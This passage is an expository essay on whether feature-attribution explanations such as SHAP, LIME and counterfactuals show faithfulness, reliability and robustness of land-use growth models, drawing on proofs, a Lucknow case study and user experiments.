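People do read SHAP values this way, however. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A planner could easily make the same mistake with a growth model. A field of average slope can have a SHAP value of zero for slope even if the model is highly sensitive to slope, so a planner who concluded that steepness doesn't matter there would be wrong about the model. The experiment used small neural networks and no land-use data, so its error rates don't carry over to a random forest trained on farmland, but it does show that the problem also occurs in models that weren't built to produce it.

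### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues approach faithfulness from what a person knows before and after receiving an explanation. Suppose that a planner knows what class of model the analysts used, such as decision trees of at most five levels, and knows its prediction for one field. Many models in the class fit these facts, and an explanation should rule some of them out. Excluding one or two eccentric models is not enough, though, so they call an explanation informative only if the set of remaining models is less complex than before. To measure complexity they use a standard quantity from learning theory, the Rademacher complexity:

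*Rₙ*(*F*) = average of [ max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

We draw *n* cells *x*₁, …, *xₙ* at random and assign each a value σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss. We then find the model in the set *F* whose outputs best match the tosses, and *Rₙ* is the average of that best match over many rounds. If *F* contains a model that matches almost any series of tosses, we learn almost nothing about other cells from knowing that the true model is in *F*. An explanation that leaves *Rₙ* unchanged therefore doesn't help us infer the model's outputs on those cells.

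In the toy model, SHAP values are informative, but they don't determine what the field would score without its road. If a planner knows only that the field scores 0.8, its score without the road could be anything from 0 to 1. If she also knows the SHAP values, 0.225 and 0.175, and that the four kinds of cell are equally common, she can narrow the range to between 0 and 0.35. The true figure is 0.3, but a different model with the same SHAP values for this field predicts 0.1. That model gives 0.5 to a cell with neither feature, 0.1 to one with only a sewer, 0.2 to one with only a road and 0.8 to one with both.

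The toy is a very small class of models. For larger ones, Günther and colleagues obtain mostly negative results, along with some guarantees that would repair them:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for | Added guarantee that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's slope at the case) | All differentiable functions; straight lines with tiny, steep ripples | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly | The slope changes little within a stated radius, for models with a known limit on slope |
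| SHAP, averaging over all cells | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Decision trees of limited depth | The developer states a limit on depth |
| Anchor (a rule that covers the case and mostly cells of the same class) | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Decision trees of limited depth | The rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual explanation | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth; functions that cannot change faster than a known rate | No closer case would change the class |

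The result for SHAP is surprising because a SHAP value depends on the model's behaviour across the whole map. The proof uses the fact that a field's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its predictions for points that share at least one exact feature value with the field. When features vary continuously, as distances do, almost no points do. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions for all the other cells in the region and still produce the required SHAP values. The proof does not apply to the toy model, where half of all cells share the field's value for "road".

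An explanation can be faithful to a model but uninformative about how the model behaves at other values. For example, if a model is a sum of deep trees, one per feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, less its average. But it gives that contribution only at the feature's value in the case being explained, and a deep tree's contribution at 400 metres from the road puts no limit on its contribution at 450 metres.

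The guarantees in the last column extend a statement about one point to a region or to the whole model. For a counterfactual explanation, the report would have to include a guarantee that no field closer to this one than the counterfactual, counting changes in all features together, falls into the other class. Software does not normally establish this, because it stops searching once it finds a nearby case with a different outcome. A typical counterfactual in a planning report is therefore uninformative unless the model is known to be simple.

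How simple a model has to be remains open. The positive result for SHAP holds however high the limit on tree depth is. A single tree might need 3,000 levels to reproduce a forest of 500 trees with six levels each, and it would still count as having limited depth. The definition only establishes whether an explanation carries some information. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much to later work, so an explanation could pass their test and still be almost useless to a planner.

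A planner who reads that the road matters wants to know what the model predicts for fields with other roads, so an explanation that accounts for only one prediction doesn't help with a plan. Defenders of these methods may object that an explanation isn't supposed to do more, and that might satisfy someone who only wants to know how the software arrived at a score. The negative results still apply if the analyst explains thousands of fields instead of one. Günther and colleagues argue that a collection of explanations is uninformative if each one in it is.

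### Zero credit for the deciding feature

A separate criticism concerns the SHAP formula itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, which might again be a road and a sewer. Every cell with a road scores 1, with or without a sewer. A cell without a road scores 1.5 if it has a sewer and −0.5 if it does not.

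In a cell with both a road and a sewer, the road alone determines the score, so removing the sewer would not change it. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for the road and 0.25 for the sewer. The average score over all four kinds of cell is 0.75. Fixing the road first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing the sewer first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing the road lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The road's SHAP value is the average of its gain and loss, which is 0.

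Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it credits a feature that cannot affect the prediction in this way, or gives no credit to one that can. The same group had already found such cases among classification and regression models. They also construct examples whose output changes gradually, which shows that the problem isn't caused by yes-or-no features. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP.

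That conclusion partly depends on what one wants the number to measure. Zero is correct for how much fixing the road shifts the average prediction over both orders, but it is wrong as an answer to whether the score depends on the road, which is what most people who look at a ranking of features want to know. A planner who ignored the road because of its zero would be ignoring the only feature that matters for that cell.

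The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value given to each coalition of features. A coalition now gets 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. The road then scores 1 and the sewer 0, as they should. In the original toy field, which scores 0.8 only because it has both features, each gets ½. These scores show which features a prediction depends on, but they no longer show how much the prediction would change if those features changed.

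For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long. The group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap in the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits and between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees, but it reached 0.84 on one dataset with a single decision tree. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is therefore too strong. The two kinds of score agreed best on simple models and poorly on boosted trees, the kind of model that planning studies use most.

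The all-or-nothing rule also has a weakness, because it treats a coalition that almost guarantees the prediction the same as one that contributes nothing to it. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) instead count how many prediction-changing inputs each coalition rules out. In their example, fixing any two of three features guarantees the prediction, so the all-or-nothing rule gives each feature a score of one third. But the numbers of prediction-changing inputs are unequal, so the new scores are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6. The method is fast for single decision trees, but it assumes that features are independent, and features such as roads and sewers are not independent of each other.

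### When methods disagree

An analyst who uses several explanation methods will often get different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had found them in conflict. Nearly all of them accepted that the numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they were bothered when the top features, their order or the direction of a feature's effect on the prediction differed between methods.

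The researchers turned these complaints into measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the model's slope. One dataset came from COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with twenty features, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a simpler model. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top features the same rank. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images that the researchers had divided into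 a few large regions, sharing 95 per cent of their top features.

Explanations that disagree may all be faithful to the model, because each may correctly answer a different question. But a planning report would present any of them under a heading such as "main drivers of growth", and readers would have no way of knowing that another software package would have produced a different list.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed to measure faithfulness. The group is small, but the reliance on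 intuition is a problem. If a planner keeps an explanation because it fits her expectations, she cannot then use it as evidence that those expectations were right.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets the developer control how much explanation methods disagree. This may spare analysts some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both mislead. The resulting model also differs from the one that training for accuracy alone would have produced.

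Bordt and colleagues think the choice between explanations does the most harm when the person explaining has an interest in the result. A team debugging its own model wants the most revealing explanation it can find, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one the applicant cannot contest. Land disputes often resemble the loan case, with a landowner or council favouring a growth area and nearby residents opposing it.

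The explaining party can choose the method and its settings, the reference cases, and often which of several equally accurate models to explain. Counterfactual explanations allow even more choice. In the credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, but the problem exists even without deception, because each option may be defensible on its own. One analyst might compare the toy field with the average cell and credit the road with 0.225. Another might reasonably compare it with cells along existing main roads, because builders rarely look elsewhere. All of those cells have a road, so the road would get no credit and the sewer would get the whole difference of 0.2. An objector at a public hearing could show that the other choice was possible, but not that it was correct.

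### Asking the model directly

Removing the road from the data and running the model again is often a simpler way to find out what the model would predict for a field without a road. In the toy example, this gives the exact figure, which the SHAP values do not determine. Bordt and colleagues likewise argue that an outside examiner can check whether an explanation matches the model only if she can run the model on cases of her choice. But if she can do that, she can test the behaviour that worries her without using the explanation.

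Bilodeau and colleagues show that testing a model by running it on different inputs provides the kind of guarantee that attributions lack. Suppose an examiner doesn't know whether a model's output depends on a certain feature, but does know a limit on how fast the output can change. She draws random values of the feature within the range of interest and runs the model on each. If the feature has no effect on the output, she will never wrongly conclude that it does. If it changes the output by more than a set amount, her chance of missing the effect shrinks towards zero as she adds runs.

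The number of runs an examiner needs grows exponentially with the number of features she varies together. In one example, she wants to know whether changes of 5 per cent in any combination of ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect this over 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. That is a modest number for a growth model, which needs as many runs to produce a single forecast map of 200 square kilometres in one-hectare cells. A planner who only wants to know how a field's score varies with its distance from the road needs one run for each distance.

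She has to decide beforehand what she wants to know, and attributions can help with that. A growth model may have dozens of inputs, and a SHAP ranking can help her choose which to test first, as long as she doesn't treat a low rank as proof that the model ignores a feature. The council also needs access to the model, which a consultant who sells forecasts may not want to give.

Some queries also describe places that do not exist, such as the lit field without a road. The model still returns a score for such a field, and that score is what the model actually predicts, even if it has no basis in anything that has happened on real land.

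## Whether an explanation shows that the model is reliable

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reaches its predictions even when those predictions are poor. Testing the second claim, that the model predicts well where its makers tested it, requires comparing its forecasts with records of what builders did. This comparison is easy to get wrong because most land stays in the same use from one decade to the next. A forecast can therefore be right about nearly all of a region without identifying a single field that changed.

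### Scoring forecasts when most land stays the same

Suppose builders develop 8 of the 100 fields around the city over ten years. A forecast that nothing will change is right about 92 fields. This forecast is the null model, the simplest baseline that a growth model should have to beat. Suppose a growth model picks 8 fields, and builders develop 3 of these. The model has 3 hits, 5 misses (fields that builders developed but the model didn't pick) and 5 false alarms (fields that the model picked but nobody developed). It is right about 90 fields, two fewer than the null model, although a planner could learn more from the growth model.

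The figure of merit avoids this problem by ignoring the land that stayed the same both in the forecast and in reality:

figure of merit = hits / (hits + misses + wrong hits + false alarms)

A wrong hit is a cell that changed, but to a different use from the one forecast. The growth model scores 3/13, or 23 per cent, and the null model scores zero. Picking 8 fields at random would score about 4 per cent, so the growth model is well above chance, but it still makes more than three errors for every hit.

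In 2008 Pontius and colleagues found that most of the land-change models they tested agreed less well with the later map than the null model did. *Attention U-Net Cellular Automata for Multi-Class Land Use and Land Cover Change* (Phapale and Sharma, 2026) cites this result and adds that deep-learning studies still rarely include this comparison.

### Ten years of growth in Lucknow

Phapale and Sharma predicted land cover in Lucknow, the capital of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where built-up land grew from 106 square kilometres in 1990 to 324 in 2020. They divided the city and its surroundings into 464,441 cells about 50 metres across and classed each as water, vegetation, built-up land or farmland. Their main model is a cellular automaton, which predicts a cell's next state from its present state and its surroundings. A neural network makes the predictions from the land cover in a square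 of 32 by 32 cells and four "drivers": elevation, distance to the nearest major road, distance to the central business district, and population density.

The researchers trained the network on the changes between 1990 and 2010 and held back those between 2010 and 2020 for a single test. For comparison, they trained a random forest and a plainer network without attention gates, which are meant to give the relevant parts of the map more influence on the prediction. They also trained each network with and without a weighting that makes errors on rare land classes count for more. They ran every version three times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training.

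| Model | Agreement with the 2020 map | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model (no change) | 91.92% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 85.20% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Plain network, unweighted | 91.71% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 20.8% |
| Plain network, weighted | 89.51% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Network with attention gates, unweighted | 91.85% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 19.3% |
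| Network with attention gates, weighted | 89.98% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |

Hits, misses and false alarms are shares of the whole study area. Only 8.1 per cent of the land changed during the test decade, and no trained model matched the null model's agreement with the 2020 map. The networks had figures of merit of about 19 to 22 per cent and missed 60 to 74 per cent of the change. The random forest missed only about half, but it did so by predicting that 57,343 cells would become built-up, when only 25,077 did.

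These models are better than guesswork, but the null model and random guessing are weak baselines. A stronger baseline, which Phapale and Sharma did not test, would be a rule that the city spreads evenly outwards from its edge. That rule might do well because 89 per cent of the new built-up cells lay within 200 metres of land that was already built up in 2010. More than 98 per cent of the new built-up cells that the models predicted correctly were in this band. Between 18 and 29 per cent of those they missed were farther out, so the models did not predict growth that jumps away from the city. Within the band, they could not predict which of many similar cells builders would choose, which a council needs to know when it has to decide between two farms on the edge of the city.

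Some of the misses may be errors in the maps. The maps show 3.6 per cent of built-up cells turning back into farmland between 2010 and 2020, which the researchers think is more likely to be misclassification than demolition. A second satellite product shows built-up land growing by 74 square kilometres in that decade, compared with 56 in the maps they used. Better maps might raise or lower the scores, but planners have to work with the existing ones.

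The choice of score also affects which model a planning office uses. Phapale and Sharma selected the training stage for each network by its average score over all land classes, a common criterion that also counts unchanged cells. If they had chosen among the networks in the same way, they would have picked the unweighted one with attention gates, which predicted only about half as much change as occurred and had the lowest figure of merit. Weighting the rare classes made the networks predict about 1.8 times as much change. An analyst's choice of training setting therefore greatly affected how much farmland the city appeared likely to lose.

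### What the Lucknow network relied on

To find out which drivers mattered, the researchers took the weighted network with attention gates, shuffled one driver's values among the cells and ran the forecast again. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on that driver. Unlike a SHAP value, this measure uses the record of what happened.

Shuffling population density lowered the figure of merit by 7.4 points on average, and shuffling distance to the business district lowered it by 1.9. Shuffling road distance or elevation changed it by only 0.2. A report to the council might summarise this as "population density drives growth, and roads hardly matter".

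The data do not support either half of that summary. The population layer places people only on built-up land, and the researchers then smoothed it over the surrounding area. It therefore partly duplicates the map of existing buildings, and much of its apparent importance may reflect the city's tendency to grow next to land that is already built up. The ribbons of buildings along roads can appear in the network's square of 32 by 32 cells, which Phapale and Sharma suggest as a reason why it gains little from the separate road layer. The low score shows that this network hardly needs that layer, but roads may still have strongly influenced where people built.

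The size of the effect also depends on the random seed. Shuffling population density lowered the score of one of the three networks by 3.4 points and that of another by 11.4, although they had the same design and training data. The effect also depends on the measure of accuracy. Shuffling any driver, including population density, changed the network's score for identifying built-up land in 2020 by less than one point, because most of that land was already built up in 2010.

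The attention gates are another example of an explanation that looks reassuring, although the network with gates did no better than the plain network without them. The gates' coefficients, which control how much information passes through, averaged 0.63 at cells that changed and 0.52 at cells that did not. On a map, this difference would make the network appear to have learned which areas to focus on.

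### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Two models can make the same predictions and still have different explanations. If street lighting again stands in exactly the cells that have a road, replacing "road" with "lighting" in the toy formula produces a new model that gives every cell in the region the same score as before. SHAP values computed by averaging over all cells credit the road but not lighting in the old model, and lighting but not the road in the new one. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but no test on existing cells can show which model is better, so neither explanation is evidence that builders care about roads rather than lighting.

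Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models at once. They start with a reference model and collect every model of a chosen type whose average error is at most a small amount ε larger:

*R*(ε) = all *f* in *F* with error(*f*) ≤ error(reference) + ε

Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. For each model in the set, Fisher and colleagues measure its reliance on a feature:

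reliance = error with the feature's values scrambled / error with the true values

A reliance of 1 means the model predicts equally well without the information in the feature, and a reliance of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. The method then gives the lowest and highest reliance across the set of models. In the toy data, the lowest reliance on the road is 1, because the lighting model does not use roads.

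They applied this to the reoffending tool COMPAS. Its formula is secret, so they fitted models that predict its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and set ε at about 10 per cent of the error. In the reference model, scrambling race and sex multiplied the error by only 1.09, but across the set, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, it ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Explaining only the reference model would not have revealed these ranges. The lower limit of 1.77 means that every good model of this type needs the information in those three features, a conclusion that no single model could support.

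However, the range depends on the type of model. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues fitted straight-line models to curved data. When the curvature was strong, the range contained the true reliance less often than it should have, and larger samples generally made this worse. The range is also difficult to compute for complicated models. *VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can now list every near-best decision tree or additive model for a dataset, but can only sample from the near-best neural networks.

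Correlated inputs make such disagreements hard to avoid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under standard training methods with some randomness, any two features from the same correlated group can be ranked in either order, depending on the training run. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always produces the same model, but its ranking is stable only because the alternatives never appear.

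This proves that reversals can happen, but not how often. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values only for cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

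Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, since trees can represent interactions between features and a linear formula can't. That is probably part of the reason, but the logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79 per cent against about 82, and its SHAP values came from a different algorithm. The strongest evidence offered is that retraining one tree method with new seeds gave identical rankings. This suggests that the seed had no effect on training, so it doesn't show how much rankings vary when training is random. Rankings varied even between neural networks, with 34.4 per cent of comparisons falling below 0.5.

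An analyst can turn this into a check by training several good models and averaging the correlations between their feature rankings for a case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana describes these thresholds as a rule of thumb that may not carry over to other data. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues suggested combining the good models' rankings into a partial order, which leaves two features unranked when the models disagree about them.

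Agreement between models trained with different seeds shows that a ranking isn't an accident of one training run, but the models could still share a fault. In Lucknow, population density ranked first and distance to the business district second with all three seeds. The order passes this test even though the density layer partly duplicates information about where the buildings are.

The explanation of a single growth model is therefore weak evidence about the city. It describes one of many models that fit the same record, and the analyst's software or random seed may have determined which one. The choice of model matters most when conditions change, because models that agree on today's land may then give different answers. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found this divergence in automated decision policies that behaved identically in the original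 setting but relied on different features. In Lucknow, Phapale and Sharma retrained their network on all three decades and projected growth to 2030. The projections from the three random seeds matched on 95 per cent of cells, but the estimated increase in built-up land ranged from 22 to 35 per cent, or about 70 to 113 square kilometres.

### Experiments with planted faults

Defenders can still argue that explanations help experts notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. To test how well this works, researchers have deliberately built faults into models and checked whether explanations reveal them.

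In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of empty sky and forest with 97 per cent accuracy. Fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, attributed much of the network's predictions to the background. Mislabelled training pictures were harder to detect. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures, the explanations of the predictions for those pictures looked much like explanations from a network trained with the correct labels.

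They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for classifying dog breeds, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the three attribution methods and 3 with the third. For a model that relied on image backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

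In these tests the pictures contained the misleading background, so the attributions could highlight it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which nobody knows what to look for. The researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands and added a hospital's tag to all the images of children before puberty, so that the network learned to use the tag. When an examiner explained a prediction for an image with the tag, the attributions highlighted it. If the examiner chose only images without the tag, the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem. The methods also did not reliably reveal that a network had learned to use a blurred background. They also raised false alarms, partly highlighting the tag even in networks that did not use it.

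The researchers then asked 200 people to rate models for classifying dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. Among participants who had not heard about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for these participants, because none led them to reject the faulty model. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep such a model out of use, but the explanations did make people somewhat more cautious. Among participants who knew about the possible faults, only one method, which tests whether a network uses a concept that the examiner names in advance, lowered the median to 2.

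A growth model can have the same kind of hidden fault. Phapale and Sharma point out that analysts often classify the land-cover map for each date separately, so differences in classification look like changes on the ground, and a model learns them along with the real changes. Suppose the later map of a district came from a sharper satellite image, which picked up farm buildings that had stood there for years. A model trained on these maps would learn that the district is growing, and its attributions would point to ordinary features such as location or distance to a river. A planner who didn't already know about the images would have no reason to be suspicious.

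Both sets of experiments used pictures, whereas a table of land-use data has named columns. This helps because an expert can recognise a name that should not be near the top of the list.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Even an explanation that contains the necessary clue is useful only if people act on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on a task close to planning, estimating the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Participants saw each apartment's features and the prediction of a simple linear model before giving their own estimate. Some participants saw the model's formula with its coefficients, and others saw only its output. Some versions of the model used two features and others used eight, but their rounded predictions were the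 same for all but one of the test apartments.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

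The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the error better than those in the first two experiments. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so planners who know their region may do better. But a formula with its coefficients is a perfectly faithful explanation, which SHAP values for a large forest can't be. Planning offices could easily add a similar warning note and have planners make their own estimates before they see the model.

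Tests with professionals are rarer. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with analysts who review suspicious card payments for an online retailer. An earlier study with three of these analysts had found that explanations made them more accurate. However, half of the payments in that study were fraudulent, compared with about 15 per cent in the analysts' real work, and the study counted every error equally, regardless of the payment's value.

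Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real proportion and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. In seven conditions with 500 payments each, analysts saw the payment details alone, the details with the model's score, or both with one of five explanations. Three of the explanations were genuine (SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models), one was random and one was irrelevant. The last two served as placebos, to show whether people respond to the content of an explanation or only to having one. The study found no evidence that the genuine explanations improved decisions.

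The study had too few analysts to show that explanations never help, and reviewing individual payments is very different from spending years on a plan. Its design is still a good template for testing explanations in a planning office, mainly because it separates the value of the explanation from the value of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known trial for failing to do this. The trial compared how five anaesthetists performed without a model and how they performed with both its warnings of low blood oxygen and SHAP values, so any improvement might have come from the warnings alone.

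In *IF-City*, the closest test with planners, Lyu, Lu and colleagues (2022) asked six urban planners and designers to use a tool of the same name to redesign a neighbourhood in the Bronx so that different groups of residents had more equal access to amenities. The tool calculates an inequality score, shows which groups and blocks contribute to it and recommends changes in floor space, with Shapley values for how much each block would help. Four of the six reached the target by trial and error, in 40 to 90 minutes. Some were sceptical of the automatic recommendations at first, but after following a few, all six found them feasible and saw large falls in the inequality score. One said that the experts trusted the recommendations.

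That trust depended on a score the tool itself calculates. The tool's resident groups came from the check-ins of 4,247 users of Foursquare, a social app, so people who don't use such apps are missing, a limitation Lyu and colleagues mention. The study shows that planners liked the explanations and could work with them, but not that they would catch an error, because it did not test them with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The inequality score is also a transparent calculation, which makes it easier to explain than a black-box forecast.

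### Faults that explanations do catch

Explanations are most useful for finding faults when a feature has a recognisable name and someone knows it should not matter so much. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020), which draws on experience from more than a hundred projects with governments and charities, lists debugging among the uses of explanations. It describes a model that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. The training records include the status of each case, but investigators often decide only long after an incident whether the officer's conduct was unjustified. A model that uses the final status relies on information that won't be available when it makes real predictions, so it will do well in tests and fail in practice. An explanation that ranks case status among the most important features would alert a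 developer to the problem.

A growth model could have a similar leak through its road map. If analysts use today's roads to predict which fields builders developed between 2010 and 2020, some of those roads will be there because of the new houses. The test score will then be too high, and road distance will probably rank suspiciously high. Miscoded inputs can also show up in explanations. If a database stores missing road distances as zero, every field without a measurement appears to lie on a main road, and a plot of SHAP values against distance might show a jump at zero. Analysts can check for both problems in the source data, and they must retrain and retest the model after correcting an error.

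A clean explanation is much weaker evidence that a model has no faults. The tests with swapped labels and blurred backgrounds show that serious faults can leave little trace in an explanation. An importance measure can still help researchers judge how much a known problem matters. Phapale and Sharma took their road network from a 2026 map, which may include roads built during the test decade. They admit that this could have favoured their models slightly, but note that road distance had little effect on the results. If road distance had ranked first, they would have needed to repeat the test with a road map from 2010.

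## Whether the model holds for futures unlike its training data

A growth model may have predicted the decade from 2010 to 2020 well, but a thirty-year plan also depends on the third claim, that the model will keep predicting well as the city changes. Extrapolation or drift can make that claim false.

Extrapolation happens when the inputs take values or combinations that the training data did not contain. If a plan puts ten-storey flats around a new railway station in a region that has never had such a district, the model will still return a probability for the surrounding fields, but no past case supports it. Drift happens when the inputs resemble the training data but their relation to the outcome has changed. Suppose that between 2010 and 2020 builders developed 20 per cent of the fields within a kilometre of a main road and 5 per cent of the others. By the 2040s, if most residents work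 from home, both shares might be 10 per cent. A model trained on the earlier decade would then predict twice the true rate near main roads and half the true rate elsewhere.

A short formula shows why these are separate problems:

average error = Σ *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of cells with features *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the model's average error on those cells. Extrapolation changes *p*(*x*), so the sum includes kinds of cell whose error nobody has measured. Drift changes *e*(*x*). A test on past data estimates the sum for the past values of *p*(*x*) and *e*(*x*).

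### What different tests can detect

In the simplest test, analysts set aside a random share of the cells, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with what happened in the cells they set aside. Most of those cells border training cells with nearly the same slope, soil and road distance, and both sets come from the same decade. The model can therefore score well by reproducing what happened in neighbouring cells, and the test includes neither an unfamiliar kind of place nor a later period.

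*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects examples of how much the measured accuracy of ecological maps depends on the choice of test points. A world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) had an R² of 0.46 with random test points but only 0.19 when the test points lay apart from the training points. For a map of a leaf trait, R² fell from 0.62 to 0.30. The measured accuracy of urban growth models probably depends just as much on the choice of test points, because new buildings cluster tightly around old ones.

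Analysts can instead divide the region into blocks and hold back whole blocks for testing. Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the methods by treating a map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon as the truth and training random forests on sample points arranged in different ways. Random splits estimated the true error well when the points were scattered evenly, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Block splits often overestimated it. When the models had to predict for a separate region, however, every method underestimated the error, including block splits, because the test data came from the same region as the training data.

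Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend splitting the data so that the test points are about as far from the training points as the places where the model will be used. Similarly, if a plan's main proposal is a new railway station, the planning office could exclude all the fields around the most recent station from training and test how well the model predicts what happened there. One old station is weak evidence about a new one, but this test resembles the plan more closely than a test on randomly chosen fields would.

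An analyst can detect drift only by training the model on one period and testing it on a later one, as Phapale and Sharma did in Lucknow. Such a test covers only the drift between those periods, and the length of the record limits how far ahead the analyst can test. With maps from 1990 to 2020, an analyst could train on the first decade and test at most twenty years ahead. The test also can't show how the model handles changes larger than those people made in the test period, which a plan may require.

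### Why a forest's forecasts level off

A random forest cannot predict an outcome larger than the largest one in its training data. Each tree sorts a case into a group of training cases and returns their average outcome, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, and the forest averages the trees. Suppose that an outcome rises by 2 units for every percentage point of land that changes use, and that the training data contain changes evenly spread between 0 and 10 points. The average outcome is 10. A straight line and a forest both fit these data almost perfectly, but they disagree about larger changes:

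| Land that changes use | Line: prediction | Line: SHAP value | Forest: prediction | Forest: SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 0 | about 10 | about 0 |
| 10 points | 20 | +10 | about 20 | about +10 |
| 100 points | 200 | +190 | about 20 | about +10 |

For a change of 100 points, every tree returns the average of the group with the largest changes, which is close to 20. The forest's SHAP value still equals the prediction's distance from the mean. It is also the same as the SHAP value for a change of 10 points, because the forest treats the two cases alike. The explanation is therefore faithful to the forest, but a reader can't tell from it that only the 10-point forecast is based on data.

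Analysts often measure uncertainty by the spread among the predictions of a forest's trees, but this does not help here either, because all the trees predict about 20. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) shows that a range computed from this spread stays the same width however far a case lies beyond the training data.

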